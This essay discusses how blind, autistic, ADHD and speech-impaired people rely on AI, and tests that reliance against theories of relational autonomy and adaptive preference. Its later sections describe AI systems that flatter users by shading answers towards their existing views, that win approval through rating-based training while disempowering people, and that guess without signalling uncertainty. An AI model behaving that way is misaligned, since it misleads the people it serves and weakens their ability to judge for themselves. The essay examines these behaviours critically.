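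Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, calls this a slippery-slope argument and objects that ethicists have not established how likely the bad outcome is, or considered enough what might prevent it. The criticism is fair when applied to the word "inevitably", because Sparrow and Sparrow argued from wages and budgets, not from a case in which a care home introduced robots and then dismissed its staff. Sørensen told the University of Agder that none of the assistive robots she had read about were in use in the homes of people who might need them, although some had been in development since 2012. Funders therefore can't have cut anyone's hours because of these robots.

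But even without better robots, a service could replace a daily visit with a chatbot that reminds someone to take their pills. Funders already cut personal assistance when no technology replaces it, and a cheaper substitute would make further cuts easier to defend. To find out whether this happens, researchers could compare people's hours of human help before and after a service introduces AI, and ask whether those people wanted the change.

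Supporters of care robots often point to a shortage of carers. Sørensen and colleagues cite a World Health Organization projection of a shortfall of up to 10 million health workers by 2030. If the alternative is no help, a robot may well be better. Sparrow and Sparrow warn against treating these as the only options, because governments could also pay for more human care. They would have older people hear from both roboticists and critics, then choose among robots, more expensive human care and shorter human visits.

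The Independent Living movement's model of personal assistance offers some protection, because the disabled person controls the budget. Suppose a man has money for 30 hours of assistance a week and buys a robot that saves him six. If he keeps the money for those six hours, he can hire someone to go swimming with him, or save the hours for a week when he is ill. If the council takes that money back, he has the same help with his chores but six fewer hours with an assistant he directs.

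## How blind, autistic and speech-impaired people rely on AI

Many disabled people already rely on AI software every day, though robot assistants have yet to reach the homes of the people they are meant for. Blind people use AI software to read labels, autistic people use it to write emails, and people who can't speak use it to finish their sentences. Most studies of these uses are small and depend on what users report, but they are the best evidence of who controls the help and what happens when it goes wrong.

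### Blind people and AI descriptions

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted for the American Foundation for the Blind, of 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled Americans who used AI. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) draws on the same survey but focuses on 290 blind and low-vision people who had AI describe pictures or read text aloud. About half did so every day. Nearly all used it to read text, and three-quarters used it to find out details such as what was in a can.

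Of these users, 21 percent said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9 percent of sighted users. One asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI replied "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user realised this was wrong because a tube doesn't contain tablets. The same answer would have sounded sensible for a bottle of pills.

The 21 percent is a rough guide to harm. Some people probably counted near misses, since the person with the tube seems to have come to no harm. But the figure leaves out any mistakes people didn't discover.

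In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared an AI app's answers with the pictures they described. The app was based on GPT-4o, and 20 blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks. Its first description of a photo was free of errors 92 percent of the time. But when people asked follow-up questions, it got 22 percent of them wrong or partly wrong and declined to answer another 11 percent. It did worst on questions about text, where it gave false information 35 percent of the time, such as the wrong dose of a medicine.

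Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came from people who had caught a mistake, such as one whose friend saw mould on a cheese that the app had called mould-free. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch because people check less when a tool is usually right. In the same researchers' earlier study of an older captioning model, only 32 percent of descriptions were fully accurate, and users were often sceptical.

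Deaf people have a similar problem with automatic captions. Of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 13 said that a mistake had hurt them. One caption user saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

Blind people also have to consider who else sees their documents. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60 percent of people who used AI descriptions would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17 percent of the disabled users would still prefer AI. These users objected to the company seeing their documents rather than to relying on AI.

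### How blind people check what they can't see

If blind users need only a reliable way to find out when an AI is wrong, rather than the ability to check its work unaided, we have to ask how reliably their methods catch its errors.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes three ways users check what an AI tells them. One person scans the barcode on a can to see whether it matches the AI's description. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the AI if it gives the same answer each time. A third calls a human volunteer about money or documents when the AI is "acting weird".

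The barcode is a better check than the extra photos because it doesn't depend on the AI's reading of an image. More photos help if the first had glare, but a model may misread a smudged label the same way every time. In *Say It My Way* (2026), some blind people checked medication labels by comparing several AI tools or asking a sighted person. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) suggests showing users where several AI descriptions disagree, which proves that at least one is wrong but can't reveal an error they all share.

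An AI could also warn people when its answer is uncertain. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports on research that found these systems often guess without any sign of it. Even accurate warnings wouldn't suit everyone. Some blind people in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) thought confidence ratings would save time by letting them skip poor results, while others thought listening to the ratings would interrupt their work.

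Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans for *More Than Just Access*. The participants mostly used AI for low-stakes tasks and preferred a person for financial or medical ones. That division is sensible, but users have to know in advance which questions are risky. Reading a soup label, for example, is low-stakes unless the person eating the soup has a nut allergy. One participant caught a mistaken measurement only because they already knew the subject, but people often use AI for subjects they don't know.

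Participants also said that using AI for small tasks let them save their requests to family and friends for things that needed a person. Their reliance on AI is safer because other people are still available. If volunteer services closed because AI seemed good enough, blind people would lose their best way to catch its mistakes.

### AI agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent clicks and types for the user rather than only describing the screen. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues had eight blind people use such an agent for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word and Excel. The agent, which used GPT-5, fully completed 52.5 percent of the commands and partly completed another 34 percent.

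Many of the failures would be hard to notice without sight. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font. It wrongly told one user that Word had no option for custom margins. When asked to save a file as a PDF, it chose the format but never clicked "Save". The success rate might have been even lower if people had given the agent everything they needed done. Some stopped giving it the kinds of task it had failed at, and some didn't use it for anything involving banking or passwords.

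Newer models are much better at using computers. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists agents based on GPT-5 with scores of 54 to 70 percent on a standard set of computer tasks, while Claude Fable 5 scored 86 percent in August 2026. On a later version of the test, which gives partial credit, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 percent for that model and 65.7 percent for its predecessor. These tests don't involve blind users, who word their requests differently and can't watch the screen for mistakes. But an agent based on one of these models would probably complete well over half the commands in the diary study.

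In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78 percent of everyday computer tasks when working as usual, but only 42 percent when it had to use a screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud to blind people. The agent may have had less training with screen readers, but the result still fits the social model of disability well, because the same agent became much less capable when it had to use a computer the way blind people do.

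The people in the diary study didn't always want the agent to take over. One wanted it to ask before clicking anything important and said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own." Another wanted it to explain how an application was organised so that "I can learn to do it myself the next time". *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes a GPT-5 tool that takes this approach by giving screen-reader users step-by-step instructions. In a test with 45 tasks, following the instructions with a screen reader succeeded 96.6 percent of the time when up to three requests for more help were allowed.

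The disability argument is against imposing self-sufficiency on people, so it gives no reason to withhold a tool like this from someone who wants to learn.

### Autistic people and the pressure to sound non-autistic

Autistic people use chatbots for more than planning. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism. Of the 239 benefits it catalogued, 36 percent were about translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating, and 24 percent were about starting or organising tasks. These figures count kinds of benefit rather than people, so they don't show how common each use is.

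One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had written three times in a week and received only a vague reply. ChatGPT turned this into a calm message asking the colleague to take the lead in fixing the problem. Others pasted in messages they had received and asked whether these had a hidden meaning. Some used ChatGPT to calm down. One typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and found the reply helpful. Another used it for difficult emotions to avoid overburdening loved ones.

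The posts also described harms. ChatGPT tends to agree with its users, which can reinforce a false belief, and one person warned others against using it to diagnose themselves with autism. Some people stopped using it even though it helped them, because they objected to its effects on the environment or on creative workers.

The most serious complaint was about masking, which means hiding autistic traits to fit in. One person had used ChatGPT for emails so often that they could no longer send one without it. They felt that algorithms were interacting with people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking".

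This person depends on ChatGPT, but their regret is that nobody hears from them any more. Taking ChatGPT away wouldn't solve this while their colleagues still expected them to write like a non-autistic person. They would have to do the masking themselves, which many autistic people find exhausting, or be thought rude. But ChatGPT may also increase the pressure to mask. If colleagues get used to polished messages, a blunt one will stand out more, and each well-received message may convince the user that their own way of writing isn't good enough.

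The researchers suggest that software could explain autistic directness to the person reading a message, so that both sides adapt. They also propose making users outline a task before the chatbot helps, because they worry that the chatbot will change from "a temporary scaffold to a permanent prosthetic". This would withhold help at the step users find hardest, and there is nothing wrong with a prosthetic being permanent if it works. Some people in the posts felt they had lost an ability, so some users might choose this feature, but the posts don't show that it should be the default.

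The study provides no way to confirm that the people posting were autistic, and little evidence about autistic people who don't write fluently. GPT-4o-mini selected the relevant posts, although two researchers checked a sample.

### AI as a working companion for people with ADHD

Many people with ADHD find it easier to start and finish a task when someone else is in the room, even if that person is silent and busy with something else. They call this body doubling. For *Two's a Crowd* (2026), Pimenova, Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 14 American software engineers with ADHD about working alongside people and AI.

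The company of other people gave the engineers social support and helped them learn a new job, but around others they had to protect their professional reputation and give up some privacy. An AI coding assistant helped them stay focused and accountable without making them feel watched or judged. It could also add to their mental load and make it harder for a team to keep a shared understanding of the work.

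It's unclear whether the engineers got more done with AI, because the researchers only interviewed them. An engineer's preference for AI may also depend on the workplace. If people hide their ADHD because they think it will harm their careers, an AI companion protects them from their colleagues' judgement but doesn't make the colleagues less judgemental. Using one may still be the best option available to someone with a deadline.

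### People who speak through a device

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to the devices and methods people use when they can't rely on speech. An AAC user might type a message for a synthetic voice to read aloud. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) cites typical speeds of 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. *It's Complicated* (2026) notes that some people manage only about two words a minute.

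Language models can make augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) faster. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, a system that expands abbreviations into full phrases. Two people with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, typed with their eyes and wrote 29 to 60 percent faster with it than with ordinary word suggestions.

Speed affects what people can say as well as how much. Weinberg and colleagues studied jokes, which often fail if they come a minute late. They interviewed seven AAC users and had five try four AI tools for making witty remarks during a conversation. When timing mattered most, people accepted less control over the words to speak sooner. This is consistent with wanting control over one's life, because someone who always speaks too late has little control over a conversation, even if they chose every word.

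*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) treats control in conversation as taking part on time, remaining the author and being recognisable as oneself. These aims can conflict. Suppose a woman who types two words a minute gets a ten-word suggestion that is nearly what she meant. Retyping it would take five minutes, so she will probably accept it. A researcher who measured only her speed would record an improvement, even though the message isn't quite what she meant.

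Training a model on the user's own words might bring its suggestions closer to what they mean. In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2025), the lead author, an AAC user, recorded seven months of his messages, trained a model on them and used it for three months. The model did well at capturing his multicultural way of speaking. But he had avoided swearing and certain jokes because he knew he was recording himself, and he removed other expressions that he didn't want a model to produce on its own, so the model sounded like a better-behaved version of him. It also sometimes suggested intimate details from his life when he was in the wrong company.

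One man's experience can't show how common these problems are. He could also type quickly and read each suggestion before anyone else saw it, and people who can't do this are at greater risk of these problems. One of the 27 AAC users in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey wanted an AI to be "my intellectual advocate" and put complex ideas into accessible words. Listeners have a harder time knowing which ideas are the user's as the AI adds more.

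### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper holds the hand or arm of a person who can't speak while that person points to letters. It spread in the United States in the early 1990s, when autistic people and people with severe intellectual disabilities seemed to produce fluent sentences, and sometimes poetry, for the first time. Parents believed they were finally hearing from their children.

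Researchers tested who was writing the messages by showing the helper and the disabled person different pictures, with neither able to see the other's. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) did this with 12 disabled people and nine helpers in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*. When the pictures differed, none of the 12 typed the name of their own picture, but they often typed the name of the helper's. Other controlled tests had similar results. The helpers were writing the messages, mostly without realising it, by guiding the other person's hand.

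Some of these messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, which led to families being separated. Even when the messages were loving, people who couldn't speak had someone else's words in place of their own, and those around them had less reason to look for a method that worked.

Defenders reply that tests make people anxious, that knowing a fact is different from being able to type it on demand, and that some people later learned to type without being touched. The first two points could explain why someone would type nothing or make mistakes, but not why the answers matched the helper's picture. Typing without being touched is much better evidence, but only for the people who can do it, and only if nobody is cueing them in some other way.

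Facilitated communication is a hard case for the disability argument because its supporters held many of the values behind that argument. They believed in disabled people's abilities and refused to treat physical help as a sign of incompetence. But they mistakenly thought the disabled person was directing the help, as in personal assistance, when the helper was.

AI could cause the same mistake. If a model predicts whole sentences from a few letters and the surrounding conversation, it may produce a plausible sentence regardless of what the user meant. The AAC users in Weinberg's studies could read a suggestion and reject it. Someone who can't read, or who selects whatever is on the screen, might appear to agree with everything the model suggests.

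Researchers could adapt the picture test to find out whether a user is the author. They could ask about something that the user knows but the model has no information about, or include wrong suggestions and see whether the user rejects them. Software can also record exactly what the user entered and what the model added, a record nobody could make when a helper held the user's hand.

Demanding such tests of every disabled person who uses predictive text would be insulting, since nobody tests its other users. The tests make sense when a person has no other way to object to a wrong message, or when a message, such as consent to surgery, could do great harm if someone else wrote it.

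### Technoableism

The philosopher Ashley Shew, who uses a prosthetic leg, coined "technoableism" for the belief that disability is a problem technology should eliminate. In *Against Technoableism* (2023), Shew argues that people who promote technology for this purpose claim to empower disabled people while implying that disabled lives are inferior until somebody fixes them. For example, news reports often celebrate exoskeletons that let paralysed people walk a short distance, although many wheelchair users would rather have more ramps.

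Shew objects to who defines the problem, not to technology itself, and doesn't blame disabled people for using it. If engineers assume the problem is a body or mind that works differently, they will build something to make that body or mind more normal, whether or not users want that.

Some disabled people want technology to reduce their impairments, and it would be patronising to tell them they have absorbed other people's prejudices. Praising a tool, such as a good pair of glasses, doesn't have to insult the people who use it.

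The charge of technoableism is therefore more convincing against some uses of AI than others. A blind person who uses AI to find out what is in a tube isn't trying to seem sighted. Software that makes autistic people's emails sound non-autistic fits Shew's description of technoableism much better, particularly if an employer offers it instead of asking managers to tolerate directness. Even then, an autistic employee may have good reasons to use it.

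### AI as a substitute for accessible design

Blind people need AI for some tasks only because websites are badly designed. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs an automated check on the home pages of a million popular websites every year. It found failures to meet accessibility standards on 97.8 percent of them in 2019 and 94.8 percent in 2025, when the average page had 51 errors. Common errors included faint text and images without descriptions. Not every error makes a page unusable, but automated checks miss many barriers.

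An AI that can guess what an unlabelled button on a website does might give the site's owner an excuse not to label it. The owner could label the button once for everybody. If blind visitors have to use AI instead, each of them has to pay for it, give up some privacy and risk a wrong guess.

Companies already sell AI as a way to avoid this work. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. Still, WebAIM's figures don't show that AI has made websites less accessible. Nearly all websites failed its tests before chatbots existed, and the share that fail has fallen slightly since. AI might also help developers find and fix errors. The worry is about what website owners and regulators will accept in future, and denying blind people a useful tool today in the hope of pressuring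 owners would be a mistake.

Eric Eggert, a web accessibility specialist, holds that disabled people should not be blamed for using AI to get round a barrier, and that the fault lies with the system that leaves the barrier in place. On this view, we can criticise companies that use AI as an excuse for leaving barriers in place without criticising the people who need it. It also suggests that a norm about how much a person relies on AI can miss the problem, because the person may be relying on it for something a website owner should have provided.

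AI can't completely replace accessible design, because people need an accessible way to use the AI itself. One blind person Dey and colleagues interviewed could hear a chatbot's answer but couldn't find it on the page to copy it. A blind respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used AI to fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The AI gave information that would have caused serious filing mistakes, which the respondent discovered only by checking with a human. With accessible forms, they could have read the questions themselves.

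## Relational autonomy and the test of what a person would endorse on reflection

Suppose Peter consults an AI before nearly every decision, from what to cook to whether to change jobs, and almost always does what it recommends. He could decide for himself if he had to, and he isn't using the AI to get around an inaccessible website. He says that his life is calmer this way and that he wouldn't want to live differently.

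Peter relies heavily on the AI, but it isn't clear that he depends on it. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction, classing asking an AI for permission as delegating judgement rather than as dependency. The AI often decides for Peter, so he has less control over decisions than the Independent Living movement wanted for disabled people. But he chose this arrangement, so it isn't obvious that anyone else should object.

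Philosophers would ask whether Peter is autonomous, meaning that he acts on motives and values that are his own. Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they thought it glorified people who need nobody, but later ones reworked the idea as "relational autonomy". Mackenzie and Stoljar's *Relational autonomy* (2000) collects essays on how oppression can damage a person's capacity for autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the book. Relational theorists agree that autonomy doesn't require self-sufficiency, but they disagree about what it does require.

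The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* separates causal theories from constitutive ones. On a causal theory, other people can help or hinder someone's autonomy but aren't part of what it is. On a constitutive theory, certain relationships or social conditions are part of the definition, just as a person can't be married without a spouse, whatever their state of mind. Both kinds of theorist would ask how years of using the AI have affected Peter's thinking, but a constitutive theorist would also ask how he now stands in relation to other people.

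### Christman's test of alienation

Procedural theorists judge a preference by how the person came to hold it rather than by its content. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman sets two conditions for autonomy. The person must be competent, which includes having self-control and access to minimally accurate information. And if they reflected on the preference in light of how it developed, they must not feel deeply alienated from it, that is, want to reject it and resist its effects. Christman imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because of a kidnapping and torture she has forgotten. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, she isn't autonomous when she serves it.

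This test is easier to pass than it may sound. People don't have to approve of a trait wholeheartedly, and they can regret how they acquired it. They don't have to actually reflect on it either, because the test is how they would react if they did. So Peter could pass even if he started asking the AI about everything after a painful divorce and wishes he had never needed to. According to *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman refuses to exclude people who affirm traditional ways of life, and objects to theories that would exclude anyone who follows a military code of unconditional obedience. By that reasoning, Peter's reliance on the AI's advice could presumably be autonomous too.

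However, Peter must be able to stop if he comes to reject the habit. Christman doesn't count an addict as autonomous if the addict sees exactly what is wrong with his life but can't change it.

The philosopher Paul Benson objected that this test can miss some influences because they also shape how a person reflects. He described a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. Learning where the idea came from might not alienate her from it, because she would use the same idea to judge its history. Someone who had asked an AI about everything since childhood could be in a similar position.

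### Benson and Westlund on answering for one's choices

Benson's own theory adds the condition that people must regard themselves as fit to answer for what they do. In another of his examples, a physician treats his excitable wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the science he appeals to, and comes to feel incompetent. She can still reason well, but Benson thinks she lacks autonomy because she no longer sees herself as fit to answer for her actions. Philosophers call this kind of theory weakly substantive, because it requires a certain self-respect but doesn't rule out any particular choice. Peter would fail Benson's condition if he asks the AI because a former partner convinced him that he can't be trusted to choose, but not if he just finds choosing dull.

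Andrea Westlund asks whether people hold themselves answerable for their choices, meaning that they are ready to respond to fair questions about those choices, though they don't have to win the argument. She contrasts such people with "deeply" deferential people, who can only repeat the views of the person they defer to, even when asked why they defer.

Suppose Peter's sister asks why he turned down a job. He is answering for himself if he says that the AI pointed out the long commute and that he hates driving, but not if he types her question into the AI and reads out the reply. If he answered by text, she might not notice the difference, because an AI can write a fluent defence of almost any choice.

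Westlund calls her condition purely formal because it favours no particular values. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, replies that expecting oneself to answer to others is already a value that people can dispute. Christman, in the same symposium, objected that if the condition is meant to make people check their reasons, they could answer to a machine "if it were cleverly programmed to ask the right questions". People can now buy such machines. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) uses philosophical discussion as a model for how an AI could change someone's mind while leaving the resulting view their own. Peter could have the AI question his decisions rather than make them.

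Westlund replied to Christman that autonomy requires people to feel that they owe others a response, as well as being able to sort through reasons. Practising on an AI might make Peter better at giving reasons without making him feel that he owes his sister any.

She also argues, in *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, that people can share authority over their choices with others. For example, a couple may give each other a say in where they live. But she thinks this power depends partly on people recognising each other's equal authority. It is hard to see how Peter could have that relation with an AI, so he seems to be handing decisions over rather than sharing them.

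### Oshana on actual social conditions

The theories so far mainly concern Peter's state of mind. Oshana (1998) argues in *Personal Autonomy and Society* that this can't be enough, because autonomous people must also have real power over the important matters in their lives. She later gives the example of a woman under the Taliban who can't travel without a male relative's permission and has no legal custody of her children. Oshana thinks the woman lacks autonomy even if she endorses these restrictions. But a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison can be autonomous as long as he is free.

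The prisoner's case shows how Oshana differs from strongly substantive theorists, who hold that some choices can't be autonomous because of what people choose. These theorists often discuss Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves house for his career and counts her own wishes as less important than his. Hill thinks she fails to respect herself as his moral equal. Oshana agrees with the strongly substantive theorists that the wife lacks autonomy, but because she is in fact subservient, not because she wants to be.

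Hill's reason doesn't fit Peter well. By deferring to software, he needn't rank himself below any other person. Oshana's theory directs attention to what would happen if he ignored the AI. If nothing would, he has kept his power over his life and seldom uses it. If his employer disciplines staff who depart from the AI's plan, he has less autonomy however content he is. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a related point about AI assistants. Users who keep the final say over whether to use an AI's draft don't necessarily control the action it leads to, so the paper also examines whether they can revise an earlier instruction. (A company's power to interfere with its users can matter even when it never uses that power, which is the subject of the next section.)

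Serene Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, objects that theories like Oshana's invite paternalism. Respect for autonomy is a common reason not to override people's choices, and oppressed people lose this protection if their oppression means they aren't autonomous. Khader gives the example of restricting beauty practices, which might reduce sexism but could also deprive disabled women of a way to resist the assumption that they have no sexuality.

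The same could happen with AI. An inaccessible workplace leaves a disabled employee with few options, so Oshana's theory implies that she has less autonomy. Her manager might then feel entitled to take away the AI that the employee relies on. A defender of Oshana can reply that the theory only describes what the employee lacks, and that the obvious remedy is to give her more options. But taking away a tool is often cheaper for a manager than fixing a workplace.

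Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these theorists are describing different dimensions of autonomy. One is the opportunity to make and carry out important decisions, another is the skill to do so, and a third is regarding oneself as entitled to. Peter could have plenty of opportunity and little skill. On this view, there is no single answer to whether he is autonomous, but the view is more useful in practice because people who lack options need something different from people who have lost confidence in their own judgement.

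### Reflective endorsement as a test for reliance

Anyone writing a norm on relying on AI needs a simpler test than these theories offer. One candidate is reflective endorsement, which makes reliance acceptable if the person would approve of it after thinking it over. Anthropic uses a version of this test for its Claude models. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman made reflective endorsement central to her account of autonomy, and accepted that a woman could autonomously choose even a subservient role if it reflected what she most deeply cared about. Friedman added that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects subservience, but that autonomy isn't the only thing worth caring about.

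The test's great strength is that it defers to the person, who doesn't have to show that they could manage alone. It also distinguishes between people whom a test of unaided ability would treat alike, such as an engineer who is glad to plan his day with AI and an autistic person who regrets relying on ChatGPT for emails. It allows for differences in what people want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Peter wants something else, so a rule written for those respondents would suit him badly.

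The test works best for people who already know what they care about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that many important decisions come before a person has a settled plan for their life. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to have a child. Whichever answer it gives, she may become someone who is grateful for it, either as a parent or as a contented childless person. Her later approval would therefore be weak evidence about whether she should have let the AI settle the question.

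Approval can also become outdated. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI could pursue someone's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. Peter may have had good reasons to approve of the arrangement in its first month, but five years later it matters whether he could still change his mind.

### When the AI shapes the reflection

If Peter asks the AI whether he relies on it too much, it may tell him what he wants to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models how such flattery affects people's beliefs. In the model, two people disagree about some quantity, and an AI that has evidence about it skews its answer to each of them towards what they already think.

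Suppose Peter thinks he saves two hours a week by using the AI, and his sister thinks he loses two, so their estimates are four hours apart. Each gives the AI's evidence the same weight as their own opinion, but the AI shifts its answer by one hour towards the view of whoever is asking. The gap shrinks to two hours if both know this and correct for it, but only to three if both think the AI is neutral.

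Let *w* be the weight they give the AI's evidence, *D* the initial gap, *b* the actual shading and *e* the shading they expect. The gap then changes by −*wD* + 2*w*(*b* − *e*). If the AI shades its answers by three hours and they expect none, consulting it widens the gap to five hours. Flattery does no harm on average to people who know how much of it to expect, but Peter probably doesn't know, and he can't find out just by asking the AI.

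Christman tries to exclude distorted reflection. He doesn't count reflection that takes place under the influence of certain drugs, under intimidation, or after an education that severely limited the person's chances to ask questions. But he describes these as factors that guarantee a particular result, whereas an AI may only make approval somewhat more likely. Excluding every influence would go too far, because friends and books influence people too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that designers are responsible for how people form preferences while using them.

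Feeling free doesn't settle the matter either. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, distinguishes material autonomy (real authority and practical capacity to decide) from perceived autonomy (the sense of being free). It reports a concern that AI systems can manipulate the sense of being free. Peter could guard against this by thinking about his reliance away from the AI, perhaps with his sister or after a few weeks without it. But a break would be a poor test for someone who depends on AI to get through the day, because they might be too busy coping to reflect.

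Reflection can also make people reject something that suits them. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but is married to someone else. When Jude thinks about his feelings, he tells himself that they are only friendly concern. That conclusion comes more from his religious upbringing than from what he wants. Similarly, a disabled woman whose parents taught her to be ashamed of needing help might conclude that she relies on AI too much, when the only problem is her shame, so her disapproval deserves as much scrutiny as Peter's approval.

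### People who cannot reflect in the required way

Christman's competence condition requires a person to have "none of the disabilities that would systematically hamper reflective decision-making". This could exclude some of the people who most need help with decisions.

A woman with a severe intellectual disability may enjoy an AI that plays music when she makes a certain sound, but never be able to consider how she came to enjoy it. In her case, it seems better to drop the test of what she would endorse on reflection and go by what she seeks out and turns away from. Applying the test would mean asking about someone with a very different mind, and in practice a relative or professional would have to guess the answer.

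Other people can reflect only at some times. In the symposium with Benson, Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera discuss Elyn Saks, who wrote a memoir of living with schizophrenia. They stress that an illness like hers impairs some abilities more than others, and that the impairment varies over time. Someone in Saks's position could decide while well how an AI should help during an episode, and whom it should contact. The test would then apply to what she approved of when well, because a rule that required her approval on the day would protect her least during an episode, when she most needed help.

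### Adaptive preferences and disabled people's reports

People sometimes approve of an arrangement because they have no alternative. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to poor options, and some philosophers think it should carry less weight for that reason. Jon Elster's classic example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Martha Nussbaum wrote about poor women in India, including one who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but something women have to put up with.

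A man who has waited a year for a therapist may decide that he prefers his chatbot. Offering him an appointment would be one way to test that preference. But having no alternative doesn't show that someone's approval is mistaken. Ed Roberts, for example, had no alternative to personal assistants and had good reason to approve of them.

Critics have used the idea that people adapt to their circumstances to discount what disabled people say about their own lives. When disabled people report that their lives are good, as many do, someone who is sure that disability is a misfortune can reply that they have merely got used to it. That person can then take any complaint from a disabled person as confirmation that disability is bad, while dismissing contentment as adaptation.

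Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argued against dismissing disabled people's preferences as adaptive. People adapt to many things, including parenthood and old age, and nobody dismisses their reports for that reason alone. A critic who discounts a preference as adaptive must already believe that the person has adapted to something bad, so the critic can't use the discounting as evidence that disability is bad. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it "common sense" that being gay was less good than being straight and could have dismissed a happy gay man's reports in the same way.

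Barnes holds that disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. Disability can still have some bad effects on this view, and Barnes (2009) accepts in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that it can be a harm in a restricted sense. *Mere Difference* (MacDougall 2025) sets out the common objection that her view would make it permissible to cause disability, when it plainly isn't. Barnes answers that causing someone's disability without their consent interferes with their life and forces them through a difficult adjustment, even if they end up no worse off. By the same reasoning, a company could wrong people by making them dependent on its AI product without their agreement, even if dependence is not in itself a harm.

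*Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) calls the widespread mistrust of disabled people's judgement an injustice, but points out that people also adapt to mistreatment and deprivation and say they are satisfied. Taking them at their word might allow the mistreatment to continue.

A person's satisfaction can be a good guide to how their life is going without being a good guide to what others owe them. A blind woman who is happy to use AI on an inaccessible website can be right that her life is going well, but the website's owner still ought to make it accessible.

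### Khader's narrower account

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but applies it to fewer cases. A preference counts as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. The account therefore needs a view of what is good for people, but only a modest one that many cultures could accept.

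Khader also denies that people with such preferences must lack autonomy, since they may be making the best of a bad situation. She describes women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because of the women's visible purity. Closing the shrine to free them would make them poorer. On her approach, an adaptive preference is a reason to improve someone's conditions and talk to them, but seldom a reason to overrule them.

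On this account, distaste is not enough to justify criticizing someone's reliance on AI. If Peter is healthy, has work he likes and sees his friends, his preference for asking the AI doesn't conflict with his basic flourishing, so it isn't adaptive in Khader's sense. The man waiting for a therapist is more likely to have an adaptive preference, particularly if he is getting worse and would gladly see one. Even then, the remedy would be to shorten the waiting list rather than to take away his chatbot.

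### Whether this protects AI users' reports

Barnes's argument also applies to people who rely heavily on AI. A critic who assumes that this reliance is bad and treats their satisfaction as a symptom of it makes the same mistake as someone who dismisses a wheelchair user's happiness.

But other critics have evidence about the product. AI companies use people's ratings to train their models, so an AI, unlike paralysis, can be designed to win the approval of the people who live with it. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to rate conversations more highly when these had more potential to disempower them. People can also come to want an AI more while liking it less, as some did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a user's wish to continue may make a product look better than it is. Such findings give critics a reason to doubt users' approval without assuming that reliance is bad.

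How much an AI's influence on its user matters depends on what the user is reporting. A blind woman who says that her AI reads letters accurately can ask a neighbour to check a few of them, and the company's training methods can't change what the letters say. But if a man says that the AI has improved his judgement, he is assessing this with the same judgement that the AI may have influenced.

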